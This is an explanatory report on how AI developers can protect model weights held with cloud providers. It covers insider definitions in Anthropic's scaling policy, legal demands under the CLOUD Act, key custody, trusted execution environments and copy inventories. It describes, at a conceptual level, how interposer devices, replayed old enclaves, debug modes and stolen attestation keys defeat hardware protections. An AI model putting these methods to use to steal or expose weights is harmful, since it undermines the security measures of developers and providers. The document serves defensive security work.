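Habryka suggested, in order of preference, that Anthropic openly exempt the major compute providers, choose another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Anthropic did none of these. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does not define "insider" or list any attackers that the company commits to resisting.

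Anthropic now commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it also expects to meet a broader test, under which a developer should be able to argue strongly that stolen weights won't make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could probably still pass this test if Amazon took Claude's weights to improve its own products. The promise that Habryka relied on is no longer in place, so the question of whether Anthropic was keeping it is mostly moot.

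The surviving old wording gives some support to each side. In its changelog, Anthropic justifies the May 2025 exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That fits Habryka's understanding much better than one that includes other companies' staff. But in the new text Anthropic also refers to "employees and other insiders", and elsewhere it counts AI systems as insiders, so it doesn't always use "insiders" to mean its own workforce.

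Anthropic now recommends stronger protection for the whole industry. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research group GovAI, that Anthropic has kept its existing ASL-3 protections but no longer commits on its own to RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand state attackers. They think this weakens its future commitments, but on balance they prefer a company to be honest about such limits than to make promises it won't keep. Under the industry-wide recommendations, developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. For a developer that rents from Google, this would solve the problem by agreement, without changing the machines.

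The ambiguity remains in Anthropic's risk reports. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 edition again puts corporate espionage within the scope of ASL-3 and sophisticated insiders outside it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides how to interpret the policy and reviews major deployment contracts against it. Anthropic also pays for a yearly outside review, which covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Outsiders still have nobody independent to ask whether a Google executive falls within the scope of ASL-3.

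### What the clouds say their staff can reach

A commenter in the thread where Clinton had replied also disputed Habryka's technical premise, arguing that a competently run cloud doesn't let its own operators get around its access controls, even if they are in the data hall. The commenter's example was AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented virtual machines.

On an older kind of cloud server, an administrator could log in to the host, the software layer that runs every customer's virtual machine, and potentially read the memory of those machines. AWS redesigned the server to remove that login. It moved networking, storage and management onto separate cards and left a very small program to divide up the processor and memory. AWS's staff can manage the server only by sending it commands from a fixed list, none of which returns a customer's data. The server checks the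 sender's identity and permission and records each command. A security chip verifies the server's basic software when it starts. AWS calls this "zero operator access" and commits to it contractually in its service terms.

NCC Group, a British security company, reviewed these claims for AWS and published its findings in 2023. It considered, among other things, whether an employee could log in to a host, whether any administrative command could expose customers' content, and whether somebody could load unapproved software onto a server. It found no gaps that would undermine the claims "as a matter of design". The commenter left out those last words when quoting the review, but they matter because NCC Group assessed the architecture, which can be sound even if the code has faults. The claims also concern commands and logins, not what a specialist could do by opening a server and attaching measuring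 equipment.

The design protects an account owner's data from AWS's operators. When a developer rents a virtual machine, the developer is the customer, and AWS's promise covers the weights in that machine's memory. On Bedrock, AWS's own Bedrock team owns the accounts that hold the weights, so the design doesn't by itself keep that team out. AWS says that Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock, also has no operator access, which would close this gap for the models that run on it. The NCC Group review came out before Mantle, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

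Google and Microsoft put more emphasis on permission and records. Google Cloud offers Access Transparency, which logs its staff's access to a customer's content, and Access Approval, which requires staff to ask the customer first. Microsoft says its engineers have no standing access to customers' data. When a support engineer needs to see some, the customer can approve or refuse the request through Customer Lockbox. These controls are useful for routine support work, but they presuppose that the provider can access the data. Microsoft's approval step also doesn't apply in some emergencies or when the authorities make a legal demand, and Google's log can omit access that the law forbids Google to disclose.

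Both companies also rent out confidential computing, which gives customers technical protection from the host. Customers who use it get a promise closer to AWS's, and the protection depends on how much it would cost to attack the chip physically.

### One employee or the whole company

The commenter and Habryka were largely talking about different kinds of thieves. A dishonest engineer at AWS who wanted a copy of Claude couldn't log in to the host, couldn't load altered software without other people's approval, and would leave a record of every command. Getting into the data hall would mean passing guards and cameras, and taking a server apart would attract attention. NCC Group's findings are good evidence that this engineer would probably fail.

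AWS itself could, in principle, take the weights. It writes the software on its servers and controls the keys that mark it as genuine, so it could add a command that reads the weights, sign the new version, and install it on the machines that run Claude. It also employs the guards and keeps the access logs. This is consistent with AWS's claim that its operators have no way to read customers' data, because the claim is about the current system, which AWS can change.

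The provider would need the cooperation of several employees. Engineers would have to write the new command, reviewers would have to approve it and security staff would have to ignore it, and any of them could report it to the authorities or a newspaper. A physical attack might need fewer people. Habryka thought that a mildly sophisticated team with unrestricted access to a typical rack could read the weights while the model was running. He based this on his reading and on conversations with people in the field, and cited no test on such a rack.

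He seems right that a determined provider could probably do it, and his critics seem right that few providers would currently want to. The developer's protection against the provider as a whole therefore rests mainly on the provider's interests, its contract and the criminal law. These are strong safeguards when the provider is a large public company that could lose thousands of other customers. They would be weaker with a small hosting firm close to bankruptcy, or one whose government is interested in the model.

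### When a court or government asks

Even a trustworthy provider will obey a valid court order. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a communications or cloud company subject to US jurisdiction that receives such an order must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. The Act grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails it stored in Ireland.

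Under the Act, officials still need legal process to get data from a provider, and for the contents of a customer's files that generally means a warrant from a judge. A provider can challenge an order, and in limited circumstances can argue that it conflicts with another country's law. The Act also allows agreements, such as those with Britain and Australia, that let a foreign government send its own orders directly to US companies.

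Congress wrote the law with emails and similar records in mind, and no publicly known case has used it to obtain a model's weights. But weights in a customer's storage account are still data under the provider's control, so an order might well cover them. This matters little for a US developer, because the authorities could go to the developer itself, and Justice Department guidance since 2017 has told prosecutors to approach business customers directly where practical. It matters more for a foreign developer. If a French company such as Mistral kept its weights in a Paris data centre run by an American company, they could still be within reach of a US court.

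Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement on 10 June 2025. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said that he couldn't, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft examines each request and resists those without a proper legal basis. His answer confirms that storage in Europe isn't a legal barrier by itself, because Microsoft would have to comply with a valid order, but it doesn't show how often governments ask for such data.

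The developer may not learn of an order to hand over the weights, because US courts can temporarily forbid a provider to tell its customer. Google's and Microsoft's access controls have exceptions, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal the order either.

### Why the holder of the key matters

In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the keys to three encrypted laptops. Investigators in Guam had obtained a warrant while looking into suspected fraud in a pandemic unemployment program. The laptops used BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, which often saves a recovery key to the owner's Microsoft account. Microsoft told Forbes that it receives about 20 requests a year for such keys and often can't help because the owner never stored the key with it.

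The two cases differed only in where the key was kept, since the encryption and Microsoft's willingness to obey a warrant were the same. The same applies to a stored checkpoint. A court can make a provider that manages the key produce readable weights, but if only the developer has the key, the authorities can't use the file even if the provider hands over all of it. They then have to go to the developer, which at least learns of the demand and can contest it.

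A customer-managed key inside the provider's own key management service (KMS) falls between these. The key may never leave the KMS, but an investigator doesn't need it if the provider can use the service to decrypt the file and hand over the result. Whether the provider can do this without the customer's permission depends on the service's design, which the provider controls. Keeping the key on a machine outside the provider avoids that dependence, unless the machine belongs to another company under the same court's authority.

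The CLOUD Act is neutral on encryption. The agreements it allows with foreign governments can't require providers to be able to decrypt data, and the Act doesn't require a company to produce a key it doesn't have.

External keys don't protect a running model in the same way, because a government could ask the provider to capture the readable weights from the machine's memory. An order to do so would require the company to build a new means of access, which goes well beyond handing over a file. US law is unsettled on whether the government can compel this. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on whether Apple had to comply.

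## How much do encryption and confidential computing protect?

Encryption can make a stored copy of a model useless to a thief, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because the chip calculates with the unencrypted values.

A developer that rents machines therefore has to control which of them get the decryption key, and then keep the decrypted weights from the machines' owner. Confidential computing addresses both problems by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that with a TEE, the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. The developer then relies less on the provider and much more on the manufacturer (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA).

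### How a TEE gets the key

When a provider loads a program into a TEE, the hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement, and signs it. The signed measurement is the attestation. The developer can detect an altered program by comparing the measurement with a hash computed from its own copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a key management service (KMS) can use the attestation to decide whether to release a key:

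1. Software on the provider's machine copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
2. The TEE creates a one-time pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the KMS an attestation containing the public key, along with the wrapped data key.
3. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with the versions the developer has approved.
4. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key and returns

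   reply = Encrypt(one-time public key, data key).

5. The TEE opens the reply with its private key and uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

The provider's machine carries all these messages but can't read the reply, because the private key never leaves the TEE. This procedure, called attested key release, also protects forgotten copies of the encrypted file, since the KMS releases the key only to an approved program in a genuine TEE.

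The developer therefore has to be sure what the approved program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader whose source code both the developer and the provider can inspect. The loader should contain no secrets, since anyone holding the program could extract them. If only one party compiles the program, that party could add a function that copies the weights out. A reproducible build lets the other party detect this by compiling the same source code and checking that the resulting program is identical.

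Attestation identifies which program is running, but not who started it. A provider could start an approved loader on its own initiative and get a working model if the key management service (KMS) released the decryption key automatically. The provider couldn't copy the weights, but it might be able to send prompts to the model unless the program also checked who was sending them.

### Where the KMS runs

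Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS.

| Location | What it protects against | Costs and remaining risks |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own KMS, in the developer's cloud account | Theft of the encrypted file; an intruder on the machine running the model | Little work, and often built-in support for TEEs; exposed to the provider and to anyone who takes over the developer's account |
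| A machine the developer controls | Also the provider, and intruders who edit policies in the cloud account | The developer has to build a secure KMS, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | Also attacks on that outside connection; the key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, and hard to preserve the key when the machine restarts |

Under the first option, the provider could still decrypt the weights. The developer can write a policy that releases the data key only to an approved TEE, but the provider runs the software that enforces the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider could bypass the policy and use the KMS to decrypt the stored file without attacking the TEE.

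The same objection applies to a KMS run by any other company if software policies are the only limit on what that company can do. Renting the KMS from a second cloud would still help somewhat, because one company would hold the encrypted weights and the other the key, and neither could decrypt the weights without obtaining what the other held.

A developer that runs its own KMS avoids this dependence but may make its own mistakes. If its KMS checks attestations badly, an intruder can substitute a malicious program and still receive the key. Traffic between the TEE and the KMS also passes through the provider's machine, so someone who controls that machine could interfere with the connection if it is badly protected.

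Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5, its two highest security levels, as effectively making the third option mandatory. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a KMS inside one has to keep running and hold the key in encrypted memory. A power cut could destroy the only copy of the key to the weights unless the developer runs several of these systems or keeps a protected backup.

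### Old programs, debug modes and stolen files

Developers replace the loader when they find a flaw in it, but the KMS keeps accepting the old version until someone removes it from the approved list. An attacker could run the old version, get it to request the key and use the flaw to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE). Since the loader isn't secret, the attacker may easily find an old copy.

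Debug mode creates a similar weakness. A TEE normally blocks the tools engineers use to pause a program and inspect its memory, but some TEEs can run with these tools enabled. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, somebody could probably also decrypt them outside a TEE. The KMS therefore has to reject attestations from TEEs in debug mode, including those engineers use for testing.

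These mistakes can also help a thief who has already taken the encrypted file and is waiting for a way to open it. Changing the key after the theft doesn't protect the stolen file, because the old key still opens it. The developer therefore has to protect the old key, and the rules for releasing it, for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention future quantum computers. The KMS's reply may be more vulnerable to these than the file is. Cryptographers expect AES-256, the usual cipher for files, to withstand quantum computers, but not older public-key methods such as RSA. If the one-time keys use RSA, a provider that recorded the reply today might recover the data key from it decades later.

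### Extending the protection to accelerators

A processor's TEE doesn't automatically cover the accelerators, which are separate chips. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own TEE. In the simplest arrangement, the key is available only inside the accelerator, and the main processor passes along encrypted weights that it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The weights are then readable in both places, so the developer has to trust both chips.

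If an accelerator has no such feature, the provider can attach it to the processor's TEE. For example, the hardware can allow only that TEE to communicate with the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine can serve as the TEE. The weights then travel between the chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't completely secure. Using the whole virtual machine as the TEE also means trusting its operating system and everything else installed on it.

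Large models need many accelerators, which constantly exchange data. Jain and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt the direct links between GPUs in the same protected group. The largest such group is one rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system. Confidential computing doesn't encrypt the ordinary network between racks, and a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for the whole cluster. The accelerator's own memory stays unencrypted because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much.

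NVIDIA's design hides the weights and model keys from the provider, the business using the model and the developer of that business's application. The company supplying the confidential-computing software shouldn't hold production keys unless it also runs the key-release service. By default, whoever runs that service doesn't administer the machines, so no single administrator controls both the machine and the key.

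NVIDIA also lists what this design doesn't protect against, including physical attacks, a dishonest key-release administrator, and side channels (information leaked through, for example, a chip's timing). The provider can still switch the machine off or refuse to start it.

### How much slower is it?

Jain and colleagues say confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to response times, citing Tan and Mi's 2024 tests of the H100 and a 2025 comparison by Chrapek and colleagues. Jain and colleagues consider this enough to discourage its use in services that need fast replies, and propose their own faster alternative.

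The slowdown from a TEE also depends on what it is protecting. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, tested a service on eight NVIDIA H800 accelerators with up to 32 customers at once. When each customer had a separate protected copy of the model, delays rose sharply with the number of customers because the copies competed for the same hardware. A developer that only wants to hide its weights from the provider can avoid much of this delay, since one protected copy can serve many customers.

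Huang and colleagues' own system, Talaria, keeps customers' text inside a TEE and does the calculations that need the weights on ordinary GPUs. In their tests, this cut the share of prompt tokens an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. But the weights stay readable on the provider's hardware, so Talaria would not help a developer that doesn't trust its provider with them.

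### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments (TEEs) that use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's main memory and processor. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the data passing through it. Battering RAM also redirects some of that data. They affect Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine. TEE.fail also affects TDX, Intel's equivalent for virtual machines.

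According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the same weakness in how these processors encrypt memory. The encrypted result depends only on the key, the data and the address where the data is stored:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data).

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so someone watching the memory can tell when a value repeats. Intel explains that the WireTap researchers used such repeats to build a dictionary linking ciphertexts to their original values. This works when there are few possible values.

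Observing encrypted memory probably doesn't reveal the weights directly. AES encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights. These have far too many possible combinations for an attacker to build a dictionary matching encrypted blocks to their contents. The weights also don't change while the model is running, so an observer would see few changes to compare. But the keys a processor uses are exposed, and a thief could use some of them to reach the weights.

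| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | At most about $1,000 | Protected data, including keys for signing attestations |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data; the ability to read and change SGX memory |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Encryption keys and keys for signing attestations |
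| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse, 2026 | AMD's Milan server processors | None; software only | The secret behind the chip's attestation key |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 that covers both WireTap and Battering RAM. A separate report by The Hacker News (2025) says the equipment for TEE.fail is all available off the shelf for under $1,000. None of these figures includes the researchers' expertise, which is probably harder to obtain than the equipment.

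The TEE.fail attack matters most for current models because it works on newer servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. The attack also works against AMD chips that have Ciphertext Hiding, a feature meant to stop people from observing encrypted memory.

The most serious loss is probably an attestation key, which a thief could use to make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE running the approved loader. A KMS that accepted the false attestation would send the thief the data key, which would decrypt any copy of the encrypted file the thief had obtained. The thief would not need physical access to the machine running the model. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can also use stolen attestation keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection, even though the interposer never touches the GPU.

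*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a newer attack that needs no interposer. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's Milan chips, then extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. These keys depend on the version of the chip's internal software, so someone with the secret could presumably make an out-of-date chip appear fully updated, which is the problem the title refers to. Guards and locked racks offer less protection against this attack, because a person who controls the machine's software may not need to open the machine.

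### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that they don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason AMD plans no mitigation. Intel said the research didn't change its earlier position. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has introduced fixes for some other attacks on memory, including some that an attacker can carry out with software alone.

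The manufacturers' position is consistent with their published limits, but those limits exclude an obvious opponent, the cloud provider, which always has physical access to the hardware. Cloud companies offer confidential computing partly so that customers don't have to trust them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". An attack using a $1,000 device seems economically viable when the target is a model that cost $100 million to train.

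TEEs are still useful against a single dishonest employee, since an engineer working remotely can't install an interposer. They are much weaker against the provider as a whole, which could send technicians to install one.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's standard, a TEE protecting weights at SL4 or SL5 must include protection against physical attacks. AMD and Intel exclude the demonstrated attacks, so a developer using one of their processors would need physical protection around the machine, as well as the TEE, to meet this standard.

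Manufacturers would have to redesign the part of the processor that encrypts memory to fix this. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by changing the encryption each time it wrote data, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic in 2026. It proposes that an organisation endorse particular machines, so that a valid signature from the chip is no longer enough. This should stop a thief from using a key extracted from an unknown computer. But if the provider endorses the machines in its own buildings, the developer still has to trust the provider.

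### A software alternative

CloakLM, a system Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, leaves the weights readable but hides how they fit together. Software for running models normally places each layer's weights in one continuous stretch of memory, in a predictable order that someone who copied the memory could use to rebuild the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across the accelerator's memory. It also fills the connection between the processor and the accelerator with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

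The researchers tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. From an unprotected copy of the memory, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The system scatters memory in pieces of two megabytes, so 64 megabytes consist of 32 pieces, which can go in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders. Trying them one by one is hopeless.

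The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It also added a little over a second per billion weights to the time needed to load a model. Once the model was running, the researchers measured no slowdown. That is a considerable advantage over a TEE, and CloakLM also works on accelerators that don't support confidential computing.

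However, the attack Jain and colleagues tested only tried different orders of the pieces until the model produced the right output. A cleverer attacker might look for pieces whose numbers fit together. Because the copied memory contains the real weights, such an attacker could also keep it and wait for better methods. Jain and colleagues claim only to make theft harder, and they accept that a determined attacker may eventually get round their defence.

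CloakLM was also tested against an attack that reads data as it travels to the accelerator, but only in simulation and on a small image classifier. It reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent, no better than a coin toss. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that CloakLM would protect a language model with a trillion weights.

CloakLM assumes the host machine is trustworthy, which is its main limitation for a developer that distrusts its provider. Cloud providers usually control the hypervisor, the software beneath the virtual machine, and anyone who controls it can look up where each piece of the model went. CloakLM is therefore more useful against another customer on the same hardware, or a thief who can reach only the accelerator or its cables. It also does not protect the checkpoint in storage, which still needs encryption.

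### Who uses confidential computing?

Public documents describe plans and projects to protect frontier weights with confidential computing, but they don't show a large developer running all its models in trusted execution environments. In 2026 *AI Security Priorities* described work "underway" by Microsoft and OpenAI on Azure, and by Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, to bring confidential computing to live services. It also noted that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. A developer might have gone further without announcing it.

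The hardware is available, but *AI Security Priorities* finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Developers have to manage keys for large numbers of machines and make attestation part of their software release process. Their engineers also have to monitor a system and investigate incidents without seeing inside it.

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the measures they considered, but did not place it among the ten most cost-effective. Some of the authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a security company that advises AI developers and could gain business from the recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the work for this kind of bias.

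Most of these projects concern deployed models. During training, developers also hold datasets, unpublished methods and checkpoints that took months of computing to produce. *AI Security Priorities* says current work has largely left these out. A thief would have little reason to attack a TEE if the same weights were readable in training storage or its backups.

A TEE also can't stop its own program from leaking. A flaw in how the loader reads a file could let an intruder run code inside the TEE, where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to leave out every software component that the loader doesn't need, because each one may contain such flaws. They also warn that an intruder could tamper with the loader during the build. At a 2016 security conference, Aumasson and Merino showed that tools for building SGX programs had been downloaded over an unencrypted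 connection, which would have let someone on the network replace them. If all parties compile the program with the same compromised tools, their copies will still match, so comparing them won't reveal the tampering.

Prompts can also leak through ordinary application logging, which NVIDIA warns its design doesn't prevent. If the approved program writes each conversation to outside storage, the attestation will still be valid, and the provider may receive a readable copy of everything the customer typed.

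## How can a developer assess and reduce the risk?

Even if a developer encrypts its main checkpoint well, a thief can still steal the model from an old snapshot. RAND warns that extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, because each gap gives a thief another way to reach the weights. The developer therefore has to find out which copies exist before deciding how to protect them.

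### Finding the copies

The developer can start by searching its own accounts for copies. A cloud's inventory tools and monthly bill show which storage, disks, snapshots, machine images and backups the developer is paying for. The search has to cover every region and account, including those of disbanded teams. Weights are easier to spot than most secrets because few other files are hundreds of gigabytes in size.

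But researchers also make compressed versions. According to RAND, models still perform decently with only four bits for each weight. At that precision, a trillion weights take up

10¹² × 0.5 byte = 500 gigabytes,

a quarter of their size at two bytes each. A search for two-terabyte files would miss this version. So would a search for the original file's fingerprint, because compressing or encrypting a file changes its fingerprint.

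Fine-tuned models belong on the list too, because they may contain nearly everything of value in the original. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions models fine-tuned by the company or its customers, which run on its own platform and on Amazon Bedrock.

RAND's guide to security controls recommends a central inventory of models in production. This is a good start, but it leaves out old checkpoints, research copies and backups. In its 2024 report, RAND accepts that researchers may copy weights to other servers without anyone keeping track. From its second security level upwards, it applies the same storage rules to these copies, and asks developers either to prevent copies that break the rules or to search for them regularly. Prevention is safer, because a search finds a copy only after it has existed for some time. Most developers probably need both at first, since preventing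 new copies doesn't remove the old ones.

The developer can't list every replica inside a provider's storage, but it can keep a list with one entry for each storage service, including the regions and deletion times that the provider publishes. A managed model service needs an entry for each region where it runs. Prompt logs, crash dumps sent to a hardware supplier, and data held by labelling or analytics companies also need entries. The list would be useful to a thief, so only a few people should be able to read it.

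### What to record about each copy

Five questions cover most of what a developer needs to know about a copy. The developer can answer part of each by checking its own accounts, but has to rely on the provider's contract or an auditor's report for the rest.

| Question | What the developer can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Permissions in its own accounts, including the right to restore a backup or change a key's policy | Which of the provider's staff could reach it |
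| Who controls the key? | Which key protects the file, and who can edit that key's policy | Whether the provider could use the key without permission |
| Which of the developer's controls does it escape? | Whether someone can copy a dummy file without approval, or past the transfer limit | Which controls the provider applies inside its own service |
| Who would notice a theft? | Whether a staged theft of a dummy file sets off an alert | What the provider logs, and whether anyone reads it |
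| When will someone destroy it? | Expiry dates in its own accounts; whether a deleted file can still be restored | When the provider overwrites its backups and old disks |

The answer to the first question has to include administrators who could give themselves access, as well as the people who already have it.

The developer can use a dummy checkpoint to help answer several of these questions. It stores a large file of random numbers for a few weeks under the same backup schedule as the real weights, then disables the file's encryption key and tries to open every copy it can find. If a copy still opens, it is encrypted with a different key or not encrypted at all, and the same is probably true of the real checkpoint's copies. After disabling the key, the developer should wait for any temporarily stored keys to expire before trying the copies, because those keys will cause false alarms.

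For the last column of the table, an audit report is usually better evidence than a contract, because someone other than the provider has checked the controls. Large clouds offer a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm records whether the provider's controls worked over a period of months. The report may leave out some services and subcontractors, so a developer should check that it covers the service that holds the weights. For example, the auditor may have tested the provider's ordinary storage but not its new AI platform. The report also usually lists precautions that the customer has to take itself.

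Some answers will remain unknown. It seems sensible to assume a bad answer in those cases until there is evidence of a better one, because otherwise the least documented copies will look the safest.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer finds 20 complete copies of its best model. The developer and all the figures below are invented.

| Copies | Who can read them | Who controls the key | Developer's controls they escape | Who would notice | When they go |
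|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 master file | 12 researchers | Developer, outside the cloud | None | Developer | When the model retires |
| 6 copies for serving customers | Serving software; key administrators | Developer, in the provider's KMS | None | Developer, from the key's log | When a region closes |
| 7 late checkpoints | 60 training staff | Provider | Two-person approval | Developer, if storage logging is on | No date |
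| 3 disk snapshots | Infrastructure staff | Provider | Approval; transfer limit | Probably nobody | No date |
| 2 copies on a managed service | The provider's service team | Provider | All | Provider | End of the contract |
| 1 backup at a storage company | That company's staff | Nobody; unencrypted | All | Probably nobody | No date |

Each copy contains the full model, so the ranking depends mainly on how easily somebody could take that copy unnoticed. The unencrypted backup ranks first, followed by the snapshots and then the checkpoints. The managed-service copies also escape all the developer's controls, but the provider guards them, and the developer can do little about them beyond negotiating the contract. To rank logs and datasets, the developer would also have to consider how much harm their contents could do.

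Rough probabilities show how much each change might help. Suppose that each copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposure in a year, and that exposure of one copy makes exposure of the others no more likely. The chance that a thief gets at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent.

With ten copies it falls to 4.9 per cent. But the unencrypted backup is surely worse than the others. If its chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the total for all 20 is

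1 − 0.995¹⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 13.6 per cent.

Deleting only that backup brings the total down to 9.1 per cent. If the developer keeps it and deletes nine of the better-protected copies, the total is 9.6 per cent. One neglected copy can therefore add more risk than nine better-protected ones, so a developer that only counts its copies could prioritise the wrong ones.

Nobody has the data to estimate these chances properly. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited news reports about Meta and Mistral. Meta had given its model to outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks involved copies the developer had given to someone else, but neither came from a cloud provider's storage. Two cases are too few to estimate a yearly percentage, so the ranking is more useful than the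 total.

### When one account reaches every copy

The calculation also assumes that thieves reach the copies separately, which is often wrong because one administrator account may be able to read or restore all 20.

In the extreme case, that account is the only way to reach any of the copies. If a thief has a 0.5 per cent chance of taking it over in a year, the chance of losing the model is also 0.5 per cent, rather than the 9.5 per cent calculated for 20 copies, and deleting 19 of them would not reduce it.

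More often, the shared account adds to the weaknesses that each copy already has. If c is the yearly chance that somebody takes over the account, and n is the number of copies, the total is

1 − (1 − c) × 0.995ⁿ.

With c at 2 per cent, this comes to 11.3 per cent for 20 copies, 6.8 per cent for ten and 2.5 per cent for one. The total stays above 2 per cent until the developer deals with the account, however many copies it deletes.

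Dividing readable copies between two accounts doesn't help with secrecy, because a thief can use whichever account is easier to take over. If each has a 2 per cent chance of takeover, the combined chance is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent.

The developer gets a very different result by keeping only encrypted files in one account and the key in another. A thief then needs both accounts, and the chance is

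0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent,

provided that the two takeovers really are independent. If the same employee administers both accounts, or both accept the same login, the chance could be close to 2 per cent again.

All of a developer's accounts with one provider share that provider's weaknesses, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key showed. A developer can avoid this by storing its keys with a different company or on its own machines.

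### Fewer copies

Deleting a copy removes all of the risk it carries, so this is usually the best remedy to try first. It adds no storage costs, but it can leave a developer serving customers from fewer regions, which slows replies for some of them, and researchers who have their own copy don't want to lose it.

RAND proposes ways for researchers to work without their own copy of the weights. They could fine-tune a model through an interface that takes in data and returns only the results they need, or run any code on a guarded server that releases very little data. In RAND's example, the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is roughly a third of 1 per cent of a one-terabyte model. For the most flexible work, RAND suggests a room with no outside connections, where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device. RAND acknowledges that much of the popular software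 for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so the change would take substantial engineering effort.

Deleting a file may leave its snapshots in place, and Google Cloud and Microsoft both allow themselves up to 180 days to clear everything. New copies also tend to appear. For its third security level, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy. This would be tedious for a company that opens a new data centre every month, but such a company probably has the most to gain from it.

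### Keys outside the provider's control

If a copy has to exist, the developer can encrypt it with a key held outside the provider. The stored file is then useless to the provider and to a thief who takes over the cloud account. The developer has to build or buy a key management service (KMS) and staff it at all hours. If the service fails, servers already running the model may continue, but no new ones can decrypt the weights. Some cloud services also stop working with files they can't read.

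The worst failure is losing the key. For its highest security level, RAND recommends having no way to recover the data if the password or security key is lost. That seems excessive for most developers, and splitting a backup key between several trusted people is a reasonable compromise.

An external key also can't protect the weights once a rented machine has decrypted them. With attested key release, the KMS releases the key only to approved software in protected hardware, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. On a managed service, the developer has to accept whatever arrangement the provider offers.

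### Separate accounts for backups and logs

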